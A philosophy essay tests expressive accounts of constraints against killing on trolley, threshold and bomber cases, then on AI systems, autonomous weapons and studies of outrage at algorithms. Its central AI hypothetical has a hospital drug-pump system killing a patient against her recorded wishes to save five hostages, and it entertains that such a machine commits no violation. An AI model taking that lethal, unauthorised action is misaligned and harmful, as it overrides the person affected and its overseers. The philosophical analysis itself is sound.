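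Steuwer's wording can sound expressive when he says that doing harm "denies the other person her special responsibility for her life". "Denies" could mean that the agent claims she lacks this responsibility, but Steuwer's argument only needs it to mean that he withholds something from her. A doorman who denies a guest entry keeps her out, and he need not express any view about her. Similarly, the agent takes a decision away from the sixth person, and she can object to that whatever his act expresses.

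Steuwer's account still supports the constraint without any reference to expression, for readers who accept his ranking of the complaints. But if the account kept only what the agent expresses and dropped the idea that he commandeers the victim's life, it would be difficult to say what the grieving killer did wrong. Expression does explain why the victim would have a further complaint against a killer who also took her life without her consent to save the five, but who never gave her a second thought and acted as though there were nobody to ask.

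## Does the account forbid the right acts?

People who doubt that a grieving killer insults his victim might still accept the expressive account if it gives the right verdicts in other cases. The table tests the account on five such cases, first by the agent's attitude and then by the act's public meaning. In each, the agent means well and is trying to save several other people.

| Case | Common verdict | Attitude | Public meaning | Do they agree? |
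|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a trolley onto one person | Permissible | No contempt | Probably no contempt | Yes |
| Causing a death as a foreseen side effect | Often permissible | No contempt | Depends on how the victim dies | Not always |
| A killing that nobody will ever recognise | Wrong | No contempt | Contempt, if one asks what people would think if they knew | No |
| A victim who consents | Disputed | No contempt | Usually no contempt | Usually |
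| A society that honours the victim | Wrong if the victim refuses | No contempt | No obvious contempt | Yes, but both seem mistaken |

The attitude column is the same in every case because a well-meaning agent shows no contempt in any of them. His attitude therefore cannot explain why some of the killings are wrong and others are not. An agent who hated his victims would show contempt in every case, even when he turned the trolley. So an expressive theorist has to rely mainly on public meaning.

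### Trolleys, bombs and medicines

Most people think a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it will kill one. The person on the side track presumably objects, so the bystander overrides her refusal. If that were enough to deny her standing, the account would forbid turning the trolley. The theorist can avoid this by adding that the bystander does not use her, since he would turn the trolley just as readily if the side track were empty.

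Nye, in *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*, describes cases that challenge this addition. A driver can reach five drowning people in time only by running over someone trapped on the road. A surgeon can save five patients only with an operation that releases lethal fumes into a room where another person is trapped. Neither needs the victim in order to save the five. Yet Nye finds the driver's choice about as abhorrent as pushing a man in front of a trolley, and says many people think the surgeon would act wrongly too.

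Public meaning might distinguish the driver from the bystander. Driving over someone looks like treating her as part of the road, while turning a trolley looks like an attempt to limit a disaster. But Nye suspects that people approve of turning the trolley because they notice the good it does more than the harm. If so, an appeal to public meaning may repeat their mistake, since how people interpret an act depends heavily on what they notice about it.

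Many people also think that a pilot may bomb a military installation although he knows the raid will kill civilians, but may not kill the same number of civilians to spread terror, even if the benefits are identical. Accounts that appeal to an act's public meaning fit this verdict fairly well, because the terror bomber uses the civilians to frighten others, but accounts that appeal to the agent's attitude fit it badly. The pilot attacking the installation might hate the civilians nearby and hope that many of them die. He is a worse man than a colleague who flies the same raid with regret, but it would be odd if only the colleague were permitted to fly it.

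Nye adds that people cannot choose their intentions at will. He borrows a puzzle from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next morning that will make you ill for a day. You cannot form the intention just because having it would make you rich. Nye infers that people cannot have moral reasons to act with one intention rather than another. Much the same seems true of contempt, which a pilot cannot give up on request.

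The expressive account does better than a rule against killing in some cases where the agent kills nobody. A doctor may give a drug to five patients who each need a fifth of the supply, even if a sixth patient who needs all of it will die. But it seems wrong to withhold the drug from a patient to watch her disease progress and learn how to cure five others. A rule against killing cannot explain this difference, but an expressive theorist can say that the second doctor treats his patient as a specimen.

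Nye also imagines that you see a utilitarian called Alastair creeping up on a man on a footbridge, ready to push him into the path of a trolley to save five people. If the only rule were that you must not push anyone yourself, you could keep quiet and let Alastair push him. On an expressive account, someone who keeps quiet for the sake of the five is treating the man's death as useful. Nye thinks it would make no moral difference if a giant Roomba or a moving steel rod were about to push the man instead, and an expressive theorist can agree, because she objects to your silence.

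However, Nye explains both cases without mentioning expression. He proposes that benefits to some people count less in favour of an act, or not at all, when they come at the expense of others. So these cases support the idea that using people is especially hard to justify, but they do not show that contempt is the reason.

### Hidden, willing and honoured victims

Suppose the agent kills the sixth person in her sleep with an undetectable poison. Her doctors blame a weak heart, and nobody else ever learns that he killed her. Believers in constraints will still think this wrong. If an act has a public meaning only when somebody interprets it, this killing has none. On Anderson and Pildes's view, though, a meaning only has to be recognisable. They were thinking of people who see an act and misunderstand it, as with the compliments in the office, so applying the idea to an act that nobody sees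 is a further step. The step seems reasonable, since a forged signature is a forgery even if nobody examines the document.

If the sixth person freely agrees to be killed to save the five, the agent does not deny her standing, because he lets her decide. Many people would then think the killing permissible, although the law in most countries does not accept consent as a defence to murder. Those who still think it wrong need an explanation other than contempt. The two readings give different verdicts if the agent despises her and is delighted that she volunteered. He shows contempt, but he does nothing to her that she has not authorised, and it is hard to see why his private delight would make the killing impermissible.

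A society that honours its victims is a bigger problem for expressive accounts. Its government has spent thirty years teaching citizens that anyone they kill to prevent several murders dies a hero. Before an agent kills a woman for this purpose, the agent and the crowd kneel to her. The agent feels only reverence, and everyone understands the ceremony as an honour, but she does not want to die. If the constraint depended on the agent's attitude or on prevailing conventions, the government's teaching would have abolished it.

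Conventions settle how people show respect in many situations. If a community came to treat bowing as an insult, visitors would have good reason not to bow. But suppose the community came to see turning a trolley away from five people and onto one as a mark of contempt for the one. It is hard to believe that a bystander would then have to let the five die.

Anderson and Pildes would tell the kneeling crowd to look at its other practices. If these people ask a woman's permission before they operate on her or marry her, a dissenter can ask why they do not need her permission to kill her, and can argue that the ceremony was insulting all along.

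This works only if the community's practices conflict. If elders arrange everyone's marriage, medical treatment and death, the theorist has to explain why the killing is wrong by appealing to the victim's own claim rather than the public meaning of the ceremony.

### When the agent's own bomb will kill the five

Kamm describes a bomber who can save his own five victims only by killing a sixth person. The case is awkward for agent-centred theories. He will have killed five people if the bomb goes off, but only one if he stops it. A theory on which he should attend to his own killings therefore seems to recommend killing the sixth person.

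Christa Johnson argues in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* that merely calling constraints agent-relative gives no guidance in a case like this. She rejects the view that people may break constraints to minimise their own violations, and proposes that constraints are relative to times as well as to agents. Presumably the bomber should then ask what he would be doing *now*, which is killing the sixth person.

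In *Deontic Constraints are Maximizing Rules*, Hammerton (2020) shows that which act is forbidden can depend on the exact rule. In his example, Sylvia must either break a promise to César today or break promises to Asha and Beth next week. A flat rule against breaking promises forbids both options, so it doesn't help her choose. She should break her promise to César if the rule is to minimise her own promise-breaking, but keep it if the rule is to minimise her promise-breaking at each moment. All three rules would forbid her to break one promise so that two strangers could keep theirs, so that standard case can't distinguish between them.

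If we replace promise-breaking with killing, only the rule about each moment clearly forbids the bomber from killing. Hammerton points out that this rule needs a supplement, because it gives no grounds for criticising someone who could easily do something today to avoid breaking a promise tomorrow but doesn't bother. The rule also doesn't explain why the present moment should matter so much to a man whose bomb is about to go off.

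Schuessler (2020), in *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability*, defends the agent-centred approach differently. He compares moral agents to managers who each look after a separate account for the same firm and should not take serious losses on their own accounts to spare colleagues larger ones. This seems to imply that someone should torture one person now if she would otherwise torture several later. Schuessler replies that a free agent can do better by never torturing anyone. If madness or a mad scientist would take away her freedom, he argues, she would not be accountable for what happened afterwards.

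That is a good reply to someone who predicts his own future crimes, but the bomber can no longer choose not to plant his bomb. On Schuessler's model, he should apparently kill the sixth person to reduce his losses, unless the five deaths already counted against him when he planted the bomb.

*Preempting Oneself* (Katz 1999) gives a reason to distrust such accounts altogether. Katz imagines a man who can gain the chance to save ten lives, at great personal risk, only by first torturing a child. If the man does both, Katz thinks, his life may deserve a better moral rating than that of a bystander who did neither, but he still should not torture the child. Katz explains this by arguing that deontologists add up good and bad deeds when they assess a person's record, but often may not do so when they decide how to act. Similarly, the bomber might improve his record by killing the sixth person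 and still have no right to do it.

Kamm looks for the explanation in the sixth person, who is inviolable no matter who planted the bomb. Bruns compares this inviolability to a solid wall. The fact that you cannot walk through a wall does not make it more important than other walls. Likewise, the bomber can think that all six people matter equally and that he has every reason to save the five but no permissible way to do it.

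On the expressive account, the bomber already wronged the five when he planted the bomb. Hammerton's work supports this timing. He imagines a thief who sets up a computer program that will steal from you and that the thief cannot switch off. Hammerton thinks the thief wrongs you when he sets up the program, and notes that the thief could confess and you could forgive him before you lost any money.

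The account is even clearer if the earlier act was an honest mistake. Suppose five people will be electrocuted because an engineer misread a wiring diagram, and he can save them only by killing a sixth. He has shown nobody contempt so far. Someone who counts only his killings will want to reduce them from five to one, whereas an expressive theorist will say that killing the sixth person would be the first time he denied someone's standing.

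Timing does not help when the contempt is still in the future. Katz tells of an army captain, Arthur MacArthur, whom a cotton broker tried to bribe with cash and a night with a beautiful woman. MacArthur handed the money to the Treasury and asked Washington for a transfer, explaining, "They are getting close to my price." Katz then imagines that Washington refuses and MacArthur commits a minor offence to get transferred. Many people would forgive him. But an agent who expects to treat five people with contempt next week may not kill someone today to stop himself. To explain why, an expressive theorist needs either Schuessler's point that the agent can simply refrain from the later contempt, or the argument that respect is not something to maximise.

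The theorist must also allow for cases in which someone who will otherwise kill five people may kill one. Kamm (2024) recalls Philippa Foot's observation that even many nonconsequentialists accept some killings of this kind. In Foot's example, the driver of a runaway tram can steer it away from five people and toward one. Unlike the bomber, who uses the sixth person, the driver does not use the one he would kill. This difference gives the right verdicts, but again the use of the victim explains them.

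A repentant bomber may feel only remorse for the five and pity for the sixth, so the attitude reading would not condemn him for killing her. He also owes the five a great deal. He would show them fresh contempt if he refused to stop the bomb by sacrificing his own arm, but not if he refused to kill the sixth person, because he has no right to sacrifice her life. This explanation seems right, but Kamm and Steuwer can also give it. The expressive account handles this version of the case better than simple agent-centred theories do, but not obviously better than theories that start from the victim.

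### Five lives and a million

Most defenders of constraints would permit the killing if enough lives depended on it. *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (Cook 2017) illustrates this view, called moderate deontology, with one murder that prevents a million others. Cook quotes Nagel, who suggests the deaths of fifty innocent people as an example of where the threshold might lie. Cook also discusses the legal philosopher Michael Moore's comparison of a constraint to a dam, which holds back water until the water rises above the top.

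A threshold for contempt is harder to explain. The sixth person refuses to die whether her death would save five people or a million, and the agent uses her in the same way in both cases. If he denies her standing when he kills her to save five, he seems to deny it when he kills her to save a million.

A theorist could accept this and say that a million lives outweigh the contempt. The philosopher Saul Smilansky objects that moderate deontology is really a "half-and-half" mixture of deontology and consequentialism. Cook answers that if the threshold is fifty deaths, constraints have something like fifty times the weight of other considerations, so the mixture is far from even. Cook's answer may settle what to call the view, but the expressive theorist still has to explain why contempt for one person should weigh as much as fifty deaths rather than four.

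Alternatively, the killing might not express contempt when the stakes are high enough. Anderson and Pildes's rule about reasons allows this, since a person who respected the sixth person might refuse to treat preventing five murders as a reason to kill her, but accept preventing a million deaths as a reason. The theorist then has to explain what changes between the two cases.

*How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)* (Johnson 2019) describes a case in which a series of nuclear devices will kill everyone from Washington to Boston unless Janik retrieves a detonator from inside an innocent bystander, which will kill the bystander. Johnson appeals to respect to try to explain why Janik may do this even though Leona, a surgeon, may not kill one patient to save five with his organs. She calls any act contrary to a constraint an *infringement*, and argues that some infringements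 are permissible even though the constraint still applies.

To show that it still applies, Johnson compares two people who each save a net 10,000 lives. Claudia, a wealthy entrepreneur, gives a million dollars to a charity. Janik kills one bystander to stop a bomb that would kill 10,001 people. Claudia can act eagerly and feel proud, but we would worry about Janik's character if he did the same. We expect him to hesitate, to mourn, and perhaps to commemorate the person he killed.

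Johnson thinks Janik should feel what the philosopher Stephen de Wijze calls *tragic-remorse*, which combines guilt and shame with pride and anguish. Ordinary remorse would suggest that he should have acted differently. Regret would be too weak, because Janik chose to kill, unlike a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Larry Alexander, a critic of moderate deontology, complains that it treats people as "expendable resources" once the threshold is reached. Johnson replies that an agent who feels tragic-remorse still respects the person he has killed.

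This should appeal to an expressive theorist, because it describes how someone could show respect for a person even while killing her. But we cannot use the emotion to locate the threshold, because someone who kills one person to save five may grieve just as deeply, and Johnson herself holds that Janik's act would be permissible even if he felt nothing.

She explains the threshold by a further requirement of respect, *acknowledgment*, which means giving everyone affected by one's choice a real place in one's deliberation. She thinks Janik would be insincere if he said he had considered the 10,001 when no number of lives could change his decision. Respect for them therefore requires a threshold, but it need not be as low as five. Doing harm is more serious than allowing it, so an agent should allow a great deal of harm before he considers killing.

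An absolutist can reply that these people would change Janik's decision whenever he could save them without killing anyone. Johnson needs the stronger claim that they must be able to change it even when saving them would violate a constraint, and an absolutist has no obvious reason to accept that. Janik's decision also depends on the size of the crowd, and he would decide the same way if any one of the 10,001 were absent, so it is unclear how the threshold acknowledges each of them as an individual.

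Still, Johnson's idea suggests how an expressive theorist could accept thresholds. Someone who lets five people die because he will not kill to save them need not be disrespecting them. But if he lets a million die and insists that the number makes no difference, his refusal starts to look contemptuous too. On this view, he still wrongs the person he kills in some way, but above a certain number he would show worse disrespect by refusing to kill. The theorist can then explain why a million lives might matter in a way that five do not, but only by comparing one kind of disrespect with another.

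Neither Johnson nor Cook derives an exact number from a theory. Johnson would have people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit. Cook recommends a "democratic appeal" to common intuitions, which would suit an expressive theorist who thinks the meaning of an act depends on shared understandings. But the citizens who kneel before the screaming woman would probably vote for a threshold of two or three, and one could not show they were wrong by appealing to their intuitions.

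## Can an AI system's act express contempt in itself?

Five gunmen are each about to shoot a hostage, and they will stop only if a particular patient in a hospital dies. An AI system controls the hospital's drug pumps. Its records show that the patient wants to live, but it gives her a fatal dose, and the hostages survive.

This is the five-murders case with a machine as the agent and the patient as the sixth person. If a man had given her the dose, an expressive theorist would say that he had shown her contempt or denied her standing. Whether the pump system could do either depends on what "expression" means. The system would need an attitude to act out of contempt, and an intention to communicate to send a contemptuous message. But its act could have a contemptuous public meaning as long as people could recognise that meaning.

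### Could a machine have the attitude?

To hold someone in contempt is to rank them too low for their claims to count, so a contemptuous machine would at least have to represent people and rank them. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines a belief as a state that represents how the world is, and a desire as a state that represents a goal or ranks possible outcomes. It argues that there are good reasons to credit many AI systems with beliefs and desires so defined, because describing their low-level algorithms would not capture what they can do. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) is more cautious. It would call a system an agent to the extent that it adapts its behaviour *as if* it had beliefs and goals. In the same way, a chess player can say that the computer wants to trade queens without thinking that it really wants anything.

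*AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains why philosophers disagree about whether language agents, which use a language model to pursue goals, can have beliefs and desires. Functionalists identify a mental state by the role it plays. If that role consists only of dispositions to think and behave in certain ways, language agents can have these states. But psychofunctionalists take the role from the scientific study of human minds, and language agents may be too different internally from people to qualify. The paper concludes that a wide range of theories allow systems like these to have beliefs and desires.

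Even if the pump system has attitudes, it need not feel contempt. It may have given the patient exactly the same weight as each hostage, like the grieving killer, though without the grief. A system that ranks patients for intensive care might come closer if it gave almost no weight to homeless people because it had learned from the records of doctors who neglected them. If this system has attitudes at all, its ranking looks a lot like contempt. Anderson and Pildes would probably still say it falls short, since on their account an attitude includes dispositions to have certain emotions.

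In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) doubts that present-day language models can respect the people they talk to. Almotahari follows Stephen Darwall in defining respect as a disposition to give something its proper weight in deliberation and to act accordingly. A boxer can respect an opponent's left hook in this sense, so it may seem that a machine could respect a patient's refusal.

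Almotahari's argument against this concerns conversation. Speakers have "discursive respect" for a listener if they take proper account of the listener's goal in the conversation and act accordingly. Someone who benefits from this respect in a cooperative activity owes respect in return, because giving nothing back would be free riding. So if language models had discursive respect for us, we would owe them respect too. Almotahari holds that we don't owe them respect, and concludes that they don't have discursive respect for us.

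A user convinced that a chatbot takes her goals into account could use the same argument to conclude that she owes it some respect. Even if Almotahari is right, a lack of respect is not contempt. A flood, for example, has neither respect nor contempt for the people it drowns. Almotahari adapts the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that "computers don't give a damn", but contempt involves ranking someone low, and something that cares about nobody has not done that.

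Denying someone's standing may require less of a machine. The most plausible charge against the grieving killer was that he acted as though the sixth person's refusal did not settle the matter, and the pump system also went ahead despite a refusal. But this charge seems to assume that the agent acts for reasons. Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, sets out an argument by Purves and colleagues that autonomous weapons do not make decisions for any reasons. If that is true of the pump system, Anderson and Pildes's rule about which reasons to act on cannot apply to it. Someone who thinks the system has beliefs and desires will reply that its reason for giving the dose was that the hostages would live.

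Leopold denies Stanley's standing by refusing to pay him money he owes. If a vending machine keeps Stanley's coin, it has not denied his standing, because the company, not the machine, owed him the drink. Likewise, the pump system can deny the patient's claim against it only if she has one. A philosopher who grants that the system has beliefs and desires must therefore still show that it has duties.

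### Could it send a message?

Suppose the pump's screen displays the words "Your life does not matter" just before the dose. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words get their meaning partly from speakers' intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have the right intentions. On their view, if a language model produced the words on the screen without those intentions, the words would strictly speaking mean nothing.

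In one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sporting equipment and assumes that she means the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false, so her intention must have helped to determine what she said, even against the obvious interpretation. They add that linguistic conventions cannot determine what is said on their own, because a speaker's intention also determines which conventions apply. For example, "There is something in the boot" could be about a car in British English or footwear in Canadian English.

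*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) defends the opposite conclusion. When people accidentally say something they do not mean, listeners can still work out what the words mean. A chatbot's words could have meaning in the same way, whether or not it intended anything. The paper does not go as far as the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who defend the "Whole Hog Thesis" that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent on a par with humans. It questions what communicative intentions ChatGPT could have, given what we know about how it works.

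This second view fits the example of the screen better. The patient would understand the words and be right to find them horrifying, whatever had produced them, but it does not follow that the machine has *told* her anything.

*AI Assertion* (2025) sets two requirements for making assertions. A system's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms. Language models trained only to predict text fail the first requirement. Models fine-tuned for correctness may meet it, but they fail the second.

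Many authors think chatbots make assertions. Almotahari quotes two of them, Freiman and Miller, who ask why an announcement over an airport loudspeaker should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. Passengers learn the same thing in the same way. Almotahari replies that people typically pass on knowledge by cooperating with their listeners, which requires discursive respect, so a machine without it must pass on knowledge in some other way.

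*AI Assertion* also considers people who use AI systems to make "proxy assertions" on their behalf, and one can extend the idea to insults. Suppose an airport's AI system announced over the loudspeaker that all passengers from a certain country were idiots. Those passengers would complain to the airport. If they then learned that nobody there had written or approved the announcement, they might decide that nobody had meant to insult them, but they would still want to know why the airport had let the system make announcements that nobody had checked.

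This debate matters for what machines say, but it does little to explain why the pump system may not kill the patient. A machine that could insult people as well as anyone might still kill the patient without displaying a word, just as a human killer might act in secret.

### Sparrow on robots that kill

The public meaning of a machine's act does not seem to require the machine to have any attitude. Suppose a shop's automatic door opens for white customers but stays shut for black ones, because the manufacturer tested the sensor only on white people. The black customers have good reason to feel insulted, although the door has no opinion of them. If lightning had damaged the sensor with the same result, they would have less reason, at least until the shop failed to repair it. The meaning of the door's behaviour therefore seems to depend on what people did or neglected to do.

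Sparrow makes a similar point about autonomous weapons. These are weapons that can identify possible targets and choose which to attack without human oversight, and that are complex enough to leave some uncertainty about whom they will attack even when they work perfectly. His objection is not that they make mistakes, since he accepts that they might tell military targets from civilian ones more reliably than people do in a restricted area where the targets are tanks, ships or aircraft.

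He is also unpersuaded by the argument that autonomous weapons need only kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. Defenders of constraints reason similarly about the five-murders case.

Sparrow's own objection starts from Nagel's principle that one must treat even an enemy as a subject. Sparrow takes this to require an "interpersonal" relationship between enemies, in which the attacker acknowledges the facts about a person that make him a legitimate target. This relationship seems to be missing when a weapon selects its own target, because in a fundamental sense, Sparrow says, nobody decides whether the target should live or die.

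He then points out that this way of thinking treats the robot as the killer. Until machines really are moral agents, one could equally well regard the robot as a tool that an officer uses to kill. The officer may not know whom it will kill, but an officer who fires a cruise missile at a location 1,000 kilometres away probably doesn't know that either, and a landmine kills whoever sets it off. If a relationship of respect is possible when using these weapons, it is hard to see why it would be impossible when using a robot.

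Sparrow has some reservations about calling every such robot a tool. The more its advocates praise its ability to make complex decisions on its own, the harder it is to believe that it merely carries out the officer's intention. A robot might have enough agency to come between the officer and the victim but too little for anyone to hold it responsible. But he suspects this worry depends on a richer notion of autonomy than the one he uses, and he expects at least some of the planned weapons to have no agency at all.

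If the robot is the killer, the problem Sparrow identifies is an absence, which is not in itself contempt. People who talk about a woman in front of her as if she weren't there insult her only because they could have spoken to her. A robot that is not a moral agent could not have treated its target as a subject, so any insult to the target must come from whoever left the decision to the robot, who is using it as a tool.

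On the tool reading, Sparrow argues that the officer can show disrespect by choosing this means of killing. He bases this on convention. He interprets widespread public hostility to autonomous weapons as a sign that people already think sending a robot to kill someone is profoundly disrespectful, and says that doing so treats the victim "like vermin".

Sparrow supports this by comparing it with the mutilation of corpses, which most people regard as a war crime even though the dead cannot suffer. Soldiers who mutilate an enemy's body do wrong because they express disrespect. What counts as mutilation can vary with time and place, but he thinks the duty to treat even an enemy's corpse with respect is more fundamental and much less open to revision.

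He acknowledges that an argument based on convention is weaker than critics of autonomous weapons might like, but he thinks it is strong enough to support a treaty banning the weapons. In a note, he adds that the argument would eventually no longer hold if people got used to these weapons, as they did to artillery and submarines. He suspects that outrage at robots killing people is more likely to grow.

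The corpse example shows that an act can be seriously wrong because of what it expresses. But Sparrow is asking which methods soldiers may use against enemies whom the laws of war already allow them to kill. Believers in the constraint hold that nobody may kill the patient by any method, so a convention about robots could only add an insult to a killing that was already wrong. Disrespect that depends on convention also seems too weak to support a constraint when lives are at stake. If a soldier could stop the murder of five prisoners only by mutilating a dead enemy, he should surely do it and apologise to the family afterwards.

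### Do ordinary weapons show more respect?

In their 2016 response to Sparrow, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves call the distinction between autonomous weapons and the weapons armies already use "illusory". If an ordinary weapon conveys no more respect for the person it kills than an autonomous one does, a lack of respect cannot be a special reason to reject autonomous weapons.

This is a strong reply to the argument from the missing relationship, though Sparrow partly anticipated it, observing that the comparison might only make people more uneasy about landmines. The reply is less effective against his argument from convention, because conventions often treat very similar acts differently. For example, lowering a body into the sea at a funeral may be physically much like tipping one off a pier, but only the second insults the dead.

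Jenkins and Purves also describe a commander who could permissibly send ordinary soldiers but expects autonomous weapons to kill fewer civilians. They suggest that sending the weapons would be consistent with an intuitive understanding of respect. This seems right, at least for the civilians, since they would hardly feel respected by a commander who chose the option likely to kill more of them in order to avoid insulting enemy soldiers.

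Sparrow had discussed a related argument, that civilians in a war zone might prefer autonomous weapons to badly trained or racist young soldiers. He replied that this preference does not amount to meaningful consent, since the attacking army is in effect offering civilians a choice between two ways of being endangered. But Jenkins and Purves do not need the civilians' consent, only the claim that respect for civilians' lives matters more than a conventional insult to combatants. Sparrow's appeal to convention makes this claim difficult to deny. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect* similarly concludes that respecting conventional attitudes provides some reason against autonomous weapons, but a fairly weak one, which more direct concerns about humanity or dignity often override.

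The commander's choice differs from the pump system's because the commander may send either force, whereas believers in the constraint think that nobody may kill the patient. So one can agree with Jenkins and Purves about the war and still condemn the fatal dose.

Madock's objection is less convincing. He imagines nations agreeing to settle their wars by having autonomous weapons fight one another in a zone without people. He thinks this must be permissible because nobody gets hurt, and he argues that views like Sparrow's wrongly forbid it. But Sparrow objects to sending robots to kill human beings. In Madock's war the robots destroy only other robots, so there is nobody for them or their owners to disrespect.

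Sparrow has since returned to the subject in *Robots and Respect Revisited*, whose subtitle moves from autonomous weapon systems to autonomous military operations. The essay is probably part of a series for the fortieth volume of *Ethics & International Affairs* (2026), for which the editors invited scholars to consider what had changed since they wrote their highly cited articles.

The tool reading is harder to defend for whole operations than for single weapons. An officer who launches one robot at least chooses when and where to use it. If he hands a whole operation over to machines, he may not choose even that. It is then harder to say that he stands in any relationship with the people they kill, though it is still easy to say who handed the operation over.

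### Do constraints apply to machines at all?

In *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing*, a chapter of *Robot Ethics 2.0* (2017), Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argue that an ethics for robots should be consequentialist because robots are not really moral agents, according to The Philosophers' Magazine's review of the book. They add that it may still be impermissible for people, who are moral agents, to create such robots.

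The example of a landslide that will bury either one person or five shows the appeal of the first claim. Nobody thinks the landslide has a duty to spare the one, so it makes sense to hope it takes the path that kills fewer people. If a robot has no more duties than a landslide, it makes sense to hope for the same from the robot, even where a person in its place would have to hold back. In that sense, a robot "should" do what would be wrong for a person.

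A critic could question whether rules of conduct apply only to moral agents in this demanding sense. *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots* sets aside conceptions of moral agency that require an ability to respond to moral reasons or justify one's judgements. It argues that a robot can work without supervision so long as we can judge the effects of its behaviour as right or wrong and the behaviour conforms to the relevant moral norms.

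A developer could give a machine a norm of this kind. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for a "deontological agent", which forbids violating a constraint even to prevent similar or greater violations by others. If the pump system had such an instruction, its developer could say that it malfunctioned when it killed the patient. But a thermostat can also malfunction without owing anyone a warm house, so the malfunction would not show that the system owed the patient anything.

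Machines may become moral agents. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, expect such progress to bring new worries, because artificial agents that do our bidding might themselves have moral standing. A machine capable of real contempt would probably be such an agent. If so, people could complain about how it treated them, but it might also have complaints against them.

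### What if no contempt is possible?

Suppose that the pump system has no duties and cannot show anyone contempt. On the expressive account, it then commits no violation by killing the patient, because it does not express contempt for her or deny her standing. If we consider only the machine's role, her death is like an accident that happens to stop five murders. The five gunmen would each have committed a violation, so the system has prevented five violations without committing any, and its act is no longer a minimising violation.

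Scheffler's puzzle about constraints therefore does not arise for such a machine. Someone who accepted the constraint only because of what killers express would have no reason to want the pump system not to act, and would have good reason to hope that it did, because five people would be saved.

Many people who believe in constraints will find this hard to accept. The patient would object just as strongly to dying for the hostages if a machine rather than a man gave her the dose. Theories that do not depend on what the killer is like can explain this more easily. Nye's view that benefits count for less when they come at someone else's expense applies to a drug pump just as it does to his giant Roomba. If he is right, there is reason to stop the pump even though it expresses nothing.

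An expressive theorist who also wants to condemn the patient's death must find a person who expressed something. Suppose the pump gave her the fatal dose because of a loose wire, and the hostages survived by luck. Unless somebody was careless about the wiring, nobody has treated her with contempt. Now suppose the hospital bought the pump knowing that it would kill any patient whose death would save several other people. The dose and the number of survivors are the same in both cases, but in the second she could have asked the hospital what gave it the right to entrust her life to such a machine.

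## Do people take a machine's decision as an insult?

If insults depend on public meaning, whether the fatal dose insulted the patient depends partly on how people in her society would understand it. On Anderson and Pildes's view, people's reactions are evidence about the question, because public meaning rests on shared understandings, but they don't settle it. If people regarded a machine's decisions much as they regard bad weather, it would be hard to argue that those decisions publicly express contempt.

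### Outrage at a biased algorithm

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) tested whether people are less angry about discrimination when an algorithm is responsible (*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*). In one experiment, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women as engineers. Some read that a human resources specialist had systematically rated women lower, and others that a self-learning algorithm had. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage averaged 73 at the specialist's actions and 61 at the algorithm's.

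Participants also rated how prejudiced the screener was, for instance whether it disliked women. The specialist's average rating was 75 and the algorithm's was 59. When the researchers adjusted for these ratings, the difference in outrage disappeared, which suggests that people were angrier at the specialist because they attributed a worse motive to a person than to an algorithm.

An adjustment like this can't prove what caused the anger, so in another experiment, with 783 people, the researchers varied the apparent motive. Some participants read that the algorithm came from a firm known for its hostility to women, and others that it came from a firm that was founded by women and paid both sexes equally. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 5.83 in the first group and 4.96 in the second. Outrage at a man who discriminated in the same way averaged 5.85. So people seem to interpret a machine's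 behaviour partly through its makers, as the customers did when the shop's automatic door stayed shut for them. The researchers acknowledge that participants may instead have disliked the firm and so judged everything it made more harshly.

In a third experiment, participants were angrier at a company that screened applicants with an algorithm than at one that used a person, even before they learned of any discrimination (24 against 11 out of 100). Learning about the discrimination increased their anger less when an algorithm was responsible, but the final ratings for the two companies, 65 and 60, were not statistically significantly different.

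The algorithm's score of 59 for prejudice is oddly high. Some participants may have been thinking of its programmers, or may have called it prejudiced only because its results were. When the researchers described an algorithm as forming humanlike tastes and opinions rather than as a tool, people attributed more prejudice to it but were no more outraged. So outrage does not simply rise with the contempt that people attribute to a machine.

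The team also surveyed 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies. They too were less outraged by a biased algorithm than by a biased man, and the gap was widest among those who said they knew most about AI. This matters for Anderson and Pildes, who care about what people would recognise if they examined their practices carefully. Perhaps people who understand these programs find their decisions less insulting. But the employees rated their own knowledge, and those who claimed the most may just have grown used to such failures.

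A later paper, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), reports a conflicting result. In four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a person who did the same thing. Since Bigman worked on both projects, rivalry between laboratories is unlikely to explain the conflict. It would be unwise to rely heavily on the claim that people see no prejudice in machines.

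### Robots that sacrifice one person

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) studied a case closer to the five murders than a rejected job application is. In two online experiments reported in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, they asked 316 people about an agent who could sacrifice one person to save four. Participants expected a robot to make the sacrifice more than they expected a human to. Far fewer thought the sacrifice was wrong when a robot made it than when a human did, according to the summary in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*. Participants blamed the human much more for acting than for holding back, but blamed the robot almost equally for either.

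These experiments do not test the constraint against killing the sixth person. The agent in them diverts a runaway vehicle and doesn't use the person who dies, and many people would let a human do that too. An expressive theorist might welcome the results, because if a robot cannot show contempt, one reason against the sacrifice is missing, and people should be readier to let the robot save the four.

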